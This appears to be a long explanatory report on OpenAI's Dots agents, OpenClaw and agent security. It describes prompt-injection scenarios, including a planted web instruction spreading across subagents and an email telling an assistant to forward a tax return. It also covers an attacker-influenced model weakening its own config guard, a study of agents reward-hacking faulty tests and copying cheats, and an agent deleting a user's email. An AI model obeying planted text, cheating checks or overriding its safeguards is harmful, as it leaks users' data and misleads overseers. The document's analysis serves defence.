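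A dot is easier to run than OpenClaw. The user has no software to maintain on a home computer, and the dot keeps running when that computer is off. MacStories' reviewer set up text messages in less than a minute, whereas he says early OpenClaw users had trouble connecting it to Apple's Messages. The monthly price is also fixed, while someone who pays a model provider for each use of OpenClaw can run up a large bill by leaving it working.

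OpenClaw's users have more control than users of dots. They can read the code to find out what the agent does with their email, or rely on other programmers to read it. Users of dots mostly have to rely on OpenAI's description and outside tests. MacStories describes a related technology, the Codex App Server, which lets other apps operate Codex, as open source, but that doesn't let users check how a dot chooses what to do.

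OpenClaw users can also switch models if another company's becomes cheaper or better, but they then have to judge which model is safe enough to access their files. OpenAI makes that choice for dots, and it used GPT-6 Astra after shelving a planned successor.

The two products also store their knowledge in different places. According to ClawBeat's summary, OpenClaw has relied on Markdown files, which are text files with simple formatting, for its memory and personality, while dots depend heavily on connections to outside tools such as calendars, email and Slack. An OpenClaw user can correct a mistake in these files and copy them to another computer. A dot user has no such files on their laptop, so they might have to teach a new agent their preferences again if they leave OpenAI.

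By September, several other companies also had agents of this kind. Shipper says dots resemble Meta's Muse, Grok Bots and Instinct, as well as OpenClaw.

### What reviewers found

Newton had access to his dot for only about two hours before he published his review on launch day. He gave it office work while he wrote. It turned down a radio appearance that clashed with another commitment, drafted an email to a lawyer about a new vacation policy, and answered questions from his bookkeeper. The hardest task was a form from an insurance broker with questions about Newton's new office building, such as how many floors it had and whether it had sprinklers. The dot found the lease, searched city websites, checked budget documents, and asked Newton some follow-up questions. It answered all but two of the broker's questions.

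Newton then asked what else they should do. The dot drafted an agenda for the next day's meeting from the transcript of an earlier one and prepared notes for a panel he would moderate. With his permission, it also emailed his speaking agent about a possible conflict in November. Newton estimated that the dot did about two hours of work and required 15 minutes of his own effort, according to *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026), a summary of his article. He discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, OpenAI's competitor, which makes his praise a little more convincing.

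His test mostly covers what ChatGPT Work was already supposed to do. Two hours is too short to find out whether a dot remembers something from last week or notices a problem overnight. Even the extra jobs came after he asked for suggestions. The time saved is also his own estimate, and a wrong answer on an insurance form might go unnoticed for months.

Dan Shipper tested his dot, Boo, for a few days before the launch and saw more of its initiative. It filtered his incoming email and Slack messages so he could decide what needed attention without opening his inbox. While he was rescheduling a flight, Boo warned him that the new time would conflict with a meeting request in Slack that he hadn't read yet. A scheduled task would have caught this only if he had thought to set one up. Boo became the main way he used ChatGPT.

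Even so, Shipper found the version he tested too buggy to recommend. He had frequent trouble with permissions, some messages got lost, and the dot often couldn't connect to the browser inside the ChatGPT app. Lost messages are serious in an agent like this one because a user who expects to hear about problems may take silence to mean that all is well. Shipper advised most people to wait a week or two for OpenAI to fix the worst problems. He saw little reason for committed users of Muse, Instinct or Grok Bots to switch unless they also used ChatGPT or Codex a lot.

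MacStories ran the longest of these tests, posting from the week of the launch until late October. Its reviewer used his dot, Puck, more and more for research, quick questions and checking email. In a later October post he still called dots "a little buggy" and wrote that scheduled tasks failed too often, for reasons that weren't always clear. Such failures are worse than a missing feature, because an always-on agent is supposed to let the user stop checking on it. He gave no count of failures, so the failure rate is unknown.

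All these reviewers are experienced with AI tools, and they mostly asked for office work. It is hard to tell from their results how well a dot would serve someone who wants help with an internet bill and wouldn't recognize a failed connection. Benedict Evans, a technology analyst, found OpenAI's idea of the audience "rather confused" because its launch video combined cute characters and wedding planning with examples for software engineers.

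Reviewers also had trouble with the number of places a dot can work. Shipper writes that he and Boo got confused about whether Boo should use its own computer, the browser in his main chat, or a separate chat that it had started and was directing. MacStories' reviewer wanted an easier way to switch a dot between several Macs. He also wanted more than one dot, which OpenAI did not yet allow for individual users.

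## Agents that direct other agents

The term "multi-agent", which Altman used when he announced Steinberger's hire, can mean three different things:

- One person's agent splits a job, gives the parts to other agents and collects the results. The agent in charge is an *orchestrator*, and the agents it starts are *subagents*.
- Several agents work on one question at the same time, and the user gets a single answer.
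- Agents that belong to different people or companies deal with each other.

OpenAI's Dots could start subagents at their launch on September 29, and GPT-6 Pro, a model for Pro subscribers, has run agents in parallel since October 16. OpenAI has only hinted at agents that negotiate with other people's agents.

### How a dot hands over work

A dot can do a small job on its own cloud computer. For a larger job, it can start separate chats in ChatGPT Work or Codex, give each a task and report back on their progress, according to ClawBeat's summary. OpenAI's *Working with Codex* calls a chat in Codex a *thread*. OpenAI recommends Work for research, documents and presentations, and Codex for writing code and running tests, so it would make sense for a dot to divide jobs the same way.

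A subagent may not know what the user has told the dot. If you mentioned last week that a customer hates phone calls, the dot has to pass this on to the subagent that writes to the customer. OpenAI's October update made dots better at judging whether to continue an old thread or open a new one, and what background to include, according to a Chinese report, 新智元's *OpenAI dots全面登陆手机，开口指挥Codex干活了* (2026). Dots can search the user's ChatGPT conversations for that background.

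In *OpenAI's Dots*, MacStories reviewer Voorhees (2026) writes that when an idea grows into a full project, he moves it to a Codex thread and leaves his dot, Puck, to manage it. He had done this a couple of times and found it a reliable way to keep the main chat short. The chat's length matters because search doesn't work in a dot's chat, so he has to scroll back to find something from earlier in the day.

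Voorhees would like one dot to direct several others. At the launch, Bonifacic (2026) reported in *Dots are OpenAI's new personal agents* that users would soon be able to control more than one dot. Voorhees got the impression that OpenAI was holding back because it might run out of server capacity. In December, according to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*, each member of a company's workspace still had a single personal dot.

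The user can follow delegated work through the dot's reports, its list of recent activity, or the thread. The reports are the quickest to read but the least reliable, because the dot may simply repeat what the subagent claimed. For important work, opening the thread is worthwhile because it shows which files the subagent used and what it did with them.

### Parallel agents in GPT-6 Pro

GPT-6 Pro works in ChatGPT's chat tab, so users don't need a dot for it. Its agents can work on different parts of a task at once. For example, if a user is choosing a city for a conference, one agent could compare venues while another compares flights. According to OpenAI's release notes, users can follow the agents' progress in the conversation and open completed tasks to see what each agent did. The notes don't mention opening a task that is still running, so users may not be able to catch a mistake until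 an agent has finished.

Splitting a question this way saves time, but the agents don't check each other's answers. If only one agent looks at flights and it gets a price wrong, the agent comparing venues has no reason to notice. OpenAI's notes describe only splitting the question, but a system could instead give several agents the same question and compare their answers. This would catch some of these mistakes, though it would use more computing power.

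### An example: preparing a client visit

Suppose you sell coffee machines and will visit a hotel chain on Thursday. You ask your dot to prepare a briefing, a slide deck and an up-to-date price calculator. This example is invented, but OpenAI suggests a similar project for dots: a presentation that combines data with customer feedback. The dot could divide the work like this:

| Agent | Job | What it receives | What it returns |
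|---|---|---|---|
| Dot | Plans the work and asks you for decisions | Your instructions, calendar and mailbox | Progress reports and the finished files |
| Research thread in Work | Finds recent news about the hotel chain | The chain's name and public web pages | A one-page briefing |
| Codex thread | Updates the price calculator | The calculator's code and a price list | A tested calculator |
| Slides thread in Work | Builds the presentation | The briefing, the chain's past orders and the calculator's prices | A slide deck |

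An ordinary mistake can pass through all of this unnoticed. Say your mailbox contains two price lists, and the dot gives Codex last year's. Codex updates the calculator, and its tests pass because they check the arithmetic, not the date on the list. The slides thread copies the prices into a deck, and the dot reports that everything is ready. Only the dot made a mistake, but the client sees the old prices. You could catch this by opening the Codex thread and checking which list it used.

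A prompt injection could spread in a similar way. Someone might hide an instruction on a web page for AI agents to include the supplier's biggest past discount in any presentation. The research thread can't reveal your discounts because it never received them, but it might copy the instruction into the briefing. The slides thread, which has the past orders, would then get the instruction from your own dot and might treat it as part of the job. If the dot asked for approval before emailing the deck, you could stop the leak, but only if you read the slides closely.

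Dividing the work can also make it safer, as long as each agent receives only what it needs. If the dot gave every thread the whole mailbox, a planted instruction could do harm in any of them.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents can also pick up bad behavior from each other's work without being told to copy it. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. *Reward hacking* here means cheating on a task to pass an automated check.

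Each agent got a programming problem with a faulty test, so correct code would always fail. For example, a test might expect 2 + 2 to equal 5. The instructions prohibited tampering with the tests or writing code for specific test inputs. If agents couldn't finish the task as specified, they were supposed to write "ABORT" and explain why. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass, typically by writing code that returned the wrong answer the test expected.

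In the team experiments, agents could open a record of their teammates' code. Most versions labeled each submission as accepted or rejected. The results below come from different experiments, all with OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna.

| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| No other agent's work | 7% |
| A record with only honest work | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, labeled accepted | 94% |
| A cheat after an AI reviewer had judged it | 34% |

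The reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet about a third of the agents that saw its verdicts cheated. A rejected cheat still shows the next agent how to pass the test. Vaid suggests testing whether removing rejected cheats from the record helps.

Agents also cheated before seeing others do it. In teams, 33% cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced this to telling agents that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. When told this, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated. Only 4 of 68 team agents with an empty record cheated when they were not told this.

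Warnings from honest agents worked best before a cheat had been accepted. After a teammate warned them in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated when the record had no labels, compared with 82% when it labeled the cheat as accepted.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the work of six neighbors, without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round. Where the honest agents gave no warnings, the share of cheaters rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. An agent was more likely to cheat if at least one neighbor did (44%) than if none did (2%). But when the networks moved to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

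The results depended heavily on the model. Five of the six main models came from OpenAI, and all five cheated more after seeing an accepted cheat. For gpt-5.6-terra, seeing one accepted cheat raised its cheating rate from 17% to 58%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid cautions that the models' ranking may depend on the setting, because another 2026 study found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

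The experiments resemble OpenAI's products in some ways. Codex also writes code and runs tests, and a dot can return to old threads that contain earlier work. A user who asks an agent to keep going until every check passes gives it a rule much like Vaid's sentence about acceptance.

However, Vaid's agents were teammates that read each other's work directly, whereas a dot's subagents report to the dot, so whether one subagent sees another's shortcut depends on what the dot passes on. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most experiments, gave every agent a problem it couldn't solve honestly, and did not test GPT-6 Astra, the model that powered dots at launch. The study shows that OpenAI's agents could spread cheating, but the 94% figure does not estimate how often a dot's subagents cheat.

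Vaid gave agents a second problem with an empty record. In the same conversation, 70% of those that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had first seen an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. If the same holds for dots, it would be safer for a dot to open a new thread for the next job after a subagent takes a shortcut.

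If each user had several dots, OpenAI's products would more closely resemble the experiments. Voorhees wants one team of dots to share its work with another team that faces a similar problem. This would save time, but it would also let a bad shortcut spread between teams.

### Agents that belong to different people

The best-known trial of agents from different owners was Moltbook, a social network where AI agents post and comment while people watch. Matt Schlicht, an American entrepreneur, launched it in late January 2026, and OpenAI had no part in it. Many of the first members were OpenClaw agents. Owners signed their agents up by sending them a link to a file with instructions to check the site every few hours and follow the instructions they found there. Whoever controlled the site could therefore give orders to many agents, some of which could read their owners' email and files.

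Within days, researchers at the security company Wiz found that Moltbook had left its database open. They could read the access keys of about 1.5 million registered agents, which would have let an attacker post as any of them. They could also edit existing posts, so an attacker could have put a prompt injection into a post that other agents already trusted. The database listed only about 17,000 human owners, and people could post while posing as agents. Moltbook is therefore poor evidence of how agents behave among themselves, but much better evidence of the security problem, because an agent there could not verify who had written the text it read.

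OpenAI's texting feature avoids this problem because a dot can text only its own user and nobody else can text the dot. But dots also read email and Slack, and some of those messages may come from other people's agents. If you and a friend both have dots, yours could, with your approval, email your friend a suggested date for dinner, and your friend's could read it and draft a reply. The two dots would then be negotiating, even though OpenAI has not built a feature for that.

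Agents can also affect each other through shared documents. Several people can edit the same Page, a document in ChatGPT's Space, each using their own ChatGPT. According to OpenAI, sharing a Page doesn't reveal anyone's private chats or memory, but anyone who can view the Page can see what the others add. If one person's agent copies a planted instruction from a website into the Page, a colleague's agent could read it there.

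A feature for negotiating between dots would need rules about what each agent may reveal and agree to. To arrange the dinner, your dot has to say you are busy on Friday, but it shouldn't say you have a job interview. Your dot also needs a way to check that the reply comes from your friend's dot, and to treat that reply as a suggestion, not an instruction.

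## What is known of Steinberger's part

OpenAI released ChatGPT Work and dots after hiring Steinberger to work on personal agents, but neither he nor the company is known to have said publicly that he led, built or advised on either product. The closest is OpenClaw's announcement of its foundation, the nonprofit that now looks after the software. It describes Claw Labs, the team Steinberger leads inside OpenAI, as working on "shared product improvements" but doesn't name the products.

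### Four claims and the evidence for them

Someone who credits Steinberger with one of these products could mean any of four things.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | ChatGPT Work | Dots |
|---|---|---|---|
| The product came after the hire | Dates | Yes, by almost five months | Yes, by seven and a half months |
| It resembles OpenClaw | A comparison of features | Partly | Closely |
| Steinberger advised on it | A statement by him or a colleague, or reporting from people involved | None known | None known |
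| Steinberger led or built it | A credit from OpenAI, or a record of his code or decisions | None known; Thibault Sottiaux was in charge of the wider app | None known; Samir Ahmed led the work |

The resemblance between dots and OpenClaw is weak evidence of Steinberger's involvement, because OpenClaw's code is public and its license lets anyone reuse it. Microsoft has borrowed from OpenClaw without hiring him. Its Scout agents are always on, like dots, and according to OpenClaw they run on OpenClaw's own technology. No one has shown that dots are tied so closely to OpenClaw.

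Advice is the hardest of the four to check, because a suggestion in a meeting can change a product without anyone outside the company hearing of it. The lack of evidence is therefore a weak reason to doubt that Steinberger advised on Work or dots. It is a stronger reason to doubt that he led them, since OpenAI has named other people as leaders.

### ChatGPT Work

In *Meet the OpenAI Engineer Leading ChatGPT’s Biggest Transformation Yet*, Sottiaux says that building the super app, the project that produced Work, mostly meant turning Codex into a general-purpose agent and then merging it into ChatGPT. His Codex team had only about 40 people two months before the interview, and the project gained resources as OpenAI closed other projects.

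He also explains why OpenAI tried again after Operator and ChatGPT agent, neither of which attracted many users. He says those products were "too early" because their models were unreliable and OpenAI had to heavily restrict what they could do. If he is right, better models made Work possible, and OpenAI would have had a reason to build it even without hiring Steinberger.

The dates also make it unlikely that he started the project. The super app effort became public in March, less than five weeks after he announced his move, and OpenAI had probably been planning it for longer than that. He could have influenced the product in the months before its July release. Even if he hadn't joined OpenAI, OpenClaw could have influenced it by showing how many people wanted an agent with fewer restrictions.

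### Dots

Dots are more likely to show Steinberger's influence. They do more of what OpenClaw did, he had been at OpenAI longer when they came out, and always-on personal agents are close to what Altman said he was hiring Steinberger for. But this evidence is circumstantial, and OpenAI put forward other people rather than him.

Altman presented dots himself, as CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent* reports, and took reporters' questions at the event. This is weak evidence of who did the work, because chief executives routinely present what their staff have built. Ahmed's role is better evidence. It means Steinberger probably didn't run the whole project, though he could still have been responsible for part of it.

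Two other DevDay sessions would have suited Steinberger. One covered how agents help small open-source teams, and the other covered a persistent personal agent that helped a team deal with a 2 a.m. outage. OpenAI's session descriptions don't name the speakers, so they don't connect him to dots either.

A talk by Steinberger about how dots came to work as they do, or a credit from Ahmed, would settle much of this. The code is private, so outsiders can't look there for the answer.

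### His job at OpenAI

Steinberger joined in February, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenClaw creator burned through $1.3 million in OpenAI API tokens*. The exact day still isn't known.

Haranas (2026), in *OpenAI 5 Huge Hires From Google, Meta, OpenClaw And ServiceNow In 2026*, reported in June that Steinberger had no official title and that his LinkedIn profile said "Member of Technical Staff". The article's label for him, "AI Agent Leader", is its own and not a title from OpenAI. The plain title doesn't mean his job is minor, since Haranas also lists Ruoming Pang, who had overseen AI infrastructure at Meta's Superintelligence Labs, as technical staff without an official title.

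Before the hire, *OpenAI in Advanced Talks to Hire OpenClaw Founder* (Lessin, Drew and Palazzolo) cited two people directly involved in the talks who expected Steinberger to bring a team with him. Claw Labs may be that team, but its size and members aren't public. "Shared product improvements" could mean that ideas from OpenClaw go into OpenAI's products, that OpenAI's engineers improve OpenClaw, or both. If ideas from OpenClaw do go into OpenAI's products, Claw Labs could have contributed to dots.

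### What he has done in public

Most of Steinberger's visible work since February has been on OpenClaw. In May he posted a screenshot of his OpenAI account showing $1,305,088.81 of spending in 30 days, which OpenAI covered. The charge was for *tokens*, the small pieces of text by which AI companies measure and bill model use. Tom's Hardware reports that three people had run about 100 Codex agents to work on OpenClaw, using 603 billion tokens in 7.6 million requests.

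The Next Web's *OpenClaw creator’s $1.3 million monthly OpenAI bill reveals the real cost* calls the bill the most concrete public figure for the cost of autonomous coding at such a scale. It comes to about $13,000 per agent for the month. The agents made some 84,000 requests a day for each of the three people. A request is a single exchange between an agent and a model, and most don't need anyone's attention, but three people can't have read more than a small part of what the agents did. They must have left much of the checking to automated tests or to other agents. Vaid's experiments on cheating show how that can go wrong when a test is faulty.

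By October the sum was about eight times larger. Steinberger said at a Cloudflare conference in San Francisco that he had used $10 million worth of tokens in a month and that "not all of that is useful", according to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw creator spent $10 million on AI tokens last month* (2026), an AI-generated summary of an InfoWorld report. Cawley's *OpenClaw creator Peter Steinberger claims he spent $10 million in tokens* (2026) gives the same figure. The amount is probably what a customer would have paid. OpenAI runs the models itself, so its own cost was likely lower.

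It is not clear how much of this went to OpenClaw and how much to work for OpenAI. Either way, Steinberger now works under conditions that hardly anyone else has. The same $10 million would buy 500,000 people a month of ChatGPT Plus. He can find out what agents can do when cost doesn't matter, but he learns little this way about what his mother could do with a $20 plan and its usage limits.

At the same event he asked, "Why is this still using my computer?" and wondered whether all of it should be in the cloud. Dots had already been running on their own cloud computers for several weeks, so he seems to agree with OpenAI's approach. But Operator was running on OpenAI's servers a year before he arrived, so his remarks don't show that he brought the idea to the company. ClawBeat's summary also gives little context, and he may have been talking about his coding agents rather than personal assistants.

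The question is still surprising coming from OpenClaw's author. In the foundation's announcement, he and his co-signers complained of AI "locked in someone else's cloud" and promised "Your agent, your machine, your rules."

InfoQ's *OpenClaw 2.0 Releases with Simplified Setup and Collaborative Agents* (2026) reported a major update to OpenClaw at the start of September, four weeks before dots came out. The update changed the software's installation, browser interface, memory, automations, plugins and security. Simpler installation makes OpenClaw a little more accessible to people who don't program, so Steinberger's aim of an agent for his mother no longer depends only on OpenAI's products.

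None of this shows that he spends most of his time on OpenClaw. His work there is visible because the project is open source, while any work on an unreleased product would stay inside the company. The public evidence would look much the same if he had spent half of every week on dots.

### The OpenClaw Foundation

Steinberger and Altman both promised in February that a foundation would take over OpenClaw. For a while the foundation had only a placeholder website and no published board or charter. *OpenClaw Struggles to Grow Up After Overnight Success*, by Osawa and Drew, reported that volunteers were still running the project and had difficulty keeping up with it.

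By the summer the foundation was a 501(c)(3), a tax-exempt charity under US law. It now has a charter, a technical steering committee and a board that includes the investor Dave Morin. Its first full-time staff were six engineers and four people in operations, most of them from OpenClaw's community. The chief architect is Vincent Koc, who previously worked on AI research and evaluation at Comet. According to AI Engineer's *Vincent Koc*, he designs the systems that make OpenClaw's agents easier to supervise. He still held the post in late November, when ClawBeat's *OpenClaw at one* (2026) summarized an interview with him.

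Steinberger has written on X that OpenAI hired him and not OpenClaw, and that the foundation has sponsors but no owners. Its list of supporters is long enough to make this plausible. The table covers the main ones named in the announcement:

| Supporter | What it provides |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | Money, use of its models, the security tool Codex Security, and Claw Labs |
| University of Michigan | The largest donation, and a research institute for work with OpenClaw |
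| Microsoft | Code for OpenClaw, and work on making it run well on Windows |
| NVIDIA | NemoClaw, a package that installs OpenClaw with NVIDIA's own open models |
| Red Hat | A dedicated team, including a core maintainer |
| Tencent | Full-time maintainers for security and stability |

Red Hat, which sells open-source software to businesses, also became a sponsor in September, as Watt (2026) announced in *Red Hat sponsors the OpenClaw Foundation to advance an open future*.

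OpenClaw's users don't depend on OpenAI's models. They can use NVIDIA's package or Claude instead. In *Weekly Update 497*, Hunt describes handing OpenClaw and other AI tools more and more of the work at Have I Been Pwned, a service that tells people when their data has leaked. He had spent $854 on Claude tokens in a couple of weeks.

The people who develop OpenClaw depend on OpenAI much more. The 100 agents in May were Codex agents, and OpenAI paid for them. At that rate the bill would be about $16 million a year. OpenClaw doesn't disclose how much it receives in donations, so outsiders can't tell whether its other supporters could cover this amount. If OpenAI stopped paying, the foundation would have to find the money elsewhere, switch to cheaper models or develop the software more slowly.

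Steinberger is the other tie to OpenAI. According to the announcement, he "keeps making the calls, especially the technical ones", so an OpenAI employee has the most say over a product that competes with dots. If a contributor offered a feature that let people move their dot's memory to OpenClaw, for example, Steinberger would have to decide whether to accept a change that would help OpenClaw's users but hurt OpenAI's subscriptions. There is no public case of him putting OpenAI first. If he did, the license would allow the other maintainers to copy the code and continue without him, and those whom Red Hat and Tencent pay would keep their salaries.

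## Why OpenClaw's access to files and apps was dangerous

An agent's *access* is everything it can read or reach, such as a mailbox, a folder or the lights at home. Its *authority* is what it may do without asking, such as sending an email or deleting a file. An agent that can search your whole mailbox but has to ask before it sends anything has wide access and narrow authority.

According to *Security trust model*, part of the project's documentation, OpenClaw can run any command on the computer, read and change files, use the network, and, once the user has connected a chat app, message anyone. In the standard setup for one person, it runs commands without asking for approval. The project calls this "intentional UX", meaning a deliberate choice about how the software should feel to use.

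### How a stranger's email can become an order

*OpenClaw 2.0, Accidentally* (Rudolph, 2026) suggests two everyday jobs for the agent. It could watch your inbox for emails from your children's school and text you when homework is due. Or, when your brother asks which iPad you bought for your dad, it could find the receipt in your email and send him the answer.

Suppose an agent reads your incoming email, can search your old email, and is allowed to send what it finds without asking you. A stranger sends you an email that looks like a school newsletter but includes a line telling any AI assistant to find the family's latest tax return and forward it. This is a prompt injection, and the agent has all the access it needs to comply.

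The attack fails if any of these is missing. An agent that can't search old email won't find the tax return, and one that has to ask permission gives you a chance to refuse. But each limit takes away something people wanted from OpenClaw. Shea-Blymyer, a researcher interviewed by Fortune (2026), said that the more access such systems have, "the more fun and interesting they're going to be", and the more dangerous.

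### Planted instructions

OpenClaw's *Prompt injection* points out that strangers who are blocked from messaging the agent can still put malicious instructions in the emails and web pages it reads.

The same page cites a 2026 contest in which people made 272,000 attacks on AI agents in 41 scenarios. An attack succeeded only if the agent took the harmful action and hid it from the user. The success rate was 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. The contest didn't test OpenClaw, but it shows how much an agent's resistance to these attacks depends on its model.

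Even a 0.5% success rate is high for attacks on an agent that reads email all day, because email costs almost nothing to send. At that rate, an attacker who reached 10,000 agents would succeed with about 50. The true risk could be higher, since the contest counted only harmful actions that the agent hid. OpenClaw also cites success rates above 80% for attackers who adapt to the best defenses.

Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent, Their Asset*, tested a live copy of OpenClaw in 12 attack scenarios, using four models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. They focused on what OpenClaw keeps between conversations, which they divide into capabilities, identity and knowledge. An attacker who corrupts any of these can influence later conversations, even after the user deletes the email that carried the attack. They conclude that the weakness is inherent in the agent's architecture, so switching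 to a better model would not be enough to fix it. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (2026) describes another test, which found serious weaknesses in OpenClaw and five related agents.

A misled agent could sometimes weaken its own protections. OpenClaw kept a list of settings that the model was not allowed to change, but its developers updated the list by hand and it fell behind as they added new settings. According to the project's advisory, OSV's *OpenClaw's gateway config mutation guard allowed unsafe model-driven config writes*, a model under an attacker's influence could make lasting changes to how the agent ran commands or where it sent credentials, if it had access to a tool reserved for the owner. The attacker could then use one successful prompt injection to gain more authority for the next.

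### Malicious add-ons

OpenClaw users can give their agent new abilities by installing skills from ClawHub, the project's marketplace. Skills often include code as well as instructions, and they operate with the agent's access to the user's tools and data.

Koi Security began checking ClawHub in late January and found that 341 of its 2,857 skills, about 12%, were malicious. According to *ASTELD* (2026), anyone with a GitHub account at least a week old could publish there. The main campaign, which researchers named ClawHavoc, used fake error messages to persuade users to run commands that installed password-stealing software. By February 5, another security team had traced at least 1,184 malicious skills to twelve accounts, according to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026). The attackers imitated the names of popular skills and inflated their own download counts and ratings, so a cautious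 user who chose a well-rated skill could still install a malicious one.

That month, OpenClaw began scanning every new skill with VirusTotal, a malware-checking service. An AI model reads the whole package and summarizes what it does. ClawHub approves skills that look harmless, adds a warning to suspicious ones and blocks malicious ones. It rescans skills daily in case they change.

Some malicious skills got past the scans. Fadilpašić (2026), in *Multiple malicious OpenClaw skills found online*, reported new cases in late June, including two that stole data from Macs. *From Instructions to Exploits* (2026) analyzed all 66,157 skills in a copy of ClawHub from April 20. Software flagged 2,473 candidates, and the researchers confirmed 627 as malicious after running the candidates and reviewing the evidence by hand. That is just under 1% of the total, far below Koi's 12%, though the two teams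 used different methods and the marketplace had grown 23-fold.

By July 15, only 23 of the 627 were still identifiable in ClawHub's records, all labeled malicious or suspicious. ClawHub had therefore become much better at removing bad skills, but removal helps less if someone has already installed one, because password-stealing software has to run only once to work.

Skills can be dangerous even when their developers mean no harm. The security company Snyk scanned 3,984 skills and found that 283 of them, about 7%, had critical flaws that exposed credentials, TechInformed reports.

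### Control panels open to the internet

Users manage OpenClaw from a control panel in their web browser. By default, they can open it only from their own computer. Some people made the panel reachable from anywhere, for example to run the agent on a rented server.

Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* counted 21,639 of these panels on January 31 by searching the internet for their page titles. Anyone could try to open them, but most still required an access token, a secret code that works like a password, according to eSecurity Planet's *OpenClaw’s Rapid Rise Exposes Thousands of AI Agents to the Public Internet*.

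Many OpenClaw installations were poorly secured. In February, the security company SecurityScorecard found OpenClaw control panels at 28,663 internet addresses in 76 countries, and SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that 12,812 installations had flaws that would let an attacker run commands remotely. Techzine's *Over 40,000 OpenClaw agents vulnerable* adds that 549 installations could be linked to earlier data breaches. None of these figures is a count of break-ins through OpenClaw.

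Later counts varied even more. SecurityScorecard reported 135,000 in February and Censys reported 63,070 on March 31. According to a comparison on longform.social, they used different methods at different times, so the figures don't show that the problem halved. Someone who gets into an owner's panel can use whatever access and authority the owner gave the agent, without having to trick the model.

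### Software flaws

OpenClaw's best-known flaw is listed as CVE-2026-25253 in the public catalog of software vulnerabilities. If a user clicked a malicious link, OpenClaw's control panel could send its access token to the attacker, who could then turn off protections and run commands on the user's computer. *CVE-2026-25253*, from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, rates the flaw 8.8 out of 10 for severity.

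GitLab notes in its advisory that keeping the panel off the internet didn't prevent this, because the user's own browser made the connection. The Hacker News' *OpenClaw Bug Enables One-Click Remote Code Execution via Malicious Link* (2026) reports that OpenClaw released a fix on January 30. NIST's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026), the entry in the US government's vulnerability database, followed on February 1. The fix came quickly, but users had to install it, and SecurityScorecard was still finding thousands of outdated copies more than a week later.

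Governments soon issued warnings. OpenClaw Hub's *CVE-2026-25253 Explained*, published on an unofficial site, dates an alert from Belgium's cybersecurity center to February 2 and one from China's industry ministry to February 5. Companies had already raised concerns. A typical example is *OpenClaw (formerly Moltbot, Clawdbot) May Signal the Next AI Security Crisis* (2026), which the security vendor Palo Alto Networks published on January 29. Later, Australia's cyber agency and its counterparts in other countries issued joint guidance that named autonomous agent frameworks as critical routes of attack for 2026.

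CVE-2026-25253 was one of hundreds of flaws in OpenClaw. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) sorted 470 of the project's advisories by the part of the software affected and the attacker's technique. The same design problems recurred. For example, OpenClaw could misidentify a message's sender or misinterpret a command when checking whether to allow it. Because each part of the software checked trust separately, an attacker could combine several small flaws into a serious attack.

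*Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,* (Akhond, Khatun and Uddin, 2026) examined security concerns that users and developers reported. The researchers started with more than 25,000 Reddit posts and 358 security-tagged reports on GitHub. AI models narrowed down the posts, and people reviewed the remainder, leaving 162 posts and 180 GitHub reports. These contained 521 examples of 59 types of weakness, most often poor control over who could do what, exposed private data, injected instructions and unsafe commands. The researchers didn't check whether an attacker could exploit each one, so the 521 are reported concerns, some of which may not be real vulnerabilities.

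### Stored passwords and keys

An agent needs passwords or access keys to use other services. Auth0's *OpenClaw's Credential Problem Is Not a Secrets Problem* says that OpenClaw kept all its keys in one unencrypted file that every skill could read. The ClawHavoc attackers specifically targeted this file. Auth0 sells login software, so it has a reason to stress the problem, but the file did allow a single malicious skill to steal every key.

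OpenClaw's *Secrets, storage, and logs* still tells users to assume that anything in the program's main folder may contain secrets or private data. The folder holds keys and transcripts. Anyone with read access to the disk can read the transcripts, which can include pasted passwords and the contents of files.

A secret can also leak when no one is trying to steal it. Akhond and colleagues reconstruct a case from a Reddit report, using dummy passwords. A user asks OpenClaw to find the fault in a project on their computer. The agent looks through the settings files, reads one that contains a key, and repeats the key in its answer. If the user shares the answer with a colleague, the colleague also gets the key.

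When Steinberger sent his agent a voice message in Morocco, it used a stored key to answer him. An agent that uses any key it finds could also use one for an attacker, or spend money its owner didn't mean to spend.

### Mistakes without an attacker

In February, Meta's director of AI alignment, who works on making AI do what people intend, said her own OpenClaw agent had deleted her email. A Business Insider headline cited in *Uncovering Security Threats and Architecting Defenses in Autonomous Agents* (2026) quotes her as saying "I had to run to my Mac mini", apparently because she had to reach the computer itself to stop the agent.

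One case can't show how often this happens, but it does show that it can happen even to an expert. Giving the agent less authority would have helped her, while better defenses against hackers would not. Examples include a rule that the agent must show its owner a list before deleting anything, or a stop button that works from a phone.

### The maintainers' defense

Steinberger thinks much of the criticism was unfair. In a post on OpenClaw's blog, he concedes that no software that runs tools, holds credentials and installs plugins is "safe by default", but argues that being open source helped OpenClaw become safer quickly. Outsiders could find problems in the code, and companies that used it helped fix them.

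He also says many security reports were worthless. Between January 10 and April 30, the project received 1,309 reports, published 535 and closed 746 as invalid. It rejected 95 of the 109 marked critical. In some reports, the supposed flaw was that the agent could run commands, which it was built to do.

Even so, the project published almost five advisories a day, and 14 of the advisories were critical. The project also decides which reports are valid. It doesn't count a prompt injection as a vulnerability unless the injection also gets past another protection, such as a login check or a sandbox. This rule makes sense for developers, who can't fix every way of misleading a model. But a user could still lose a tax return to a malicious email in an attack that the project doesn't count as a vulnerability.

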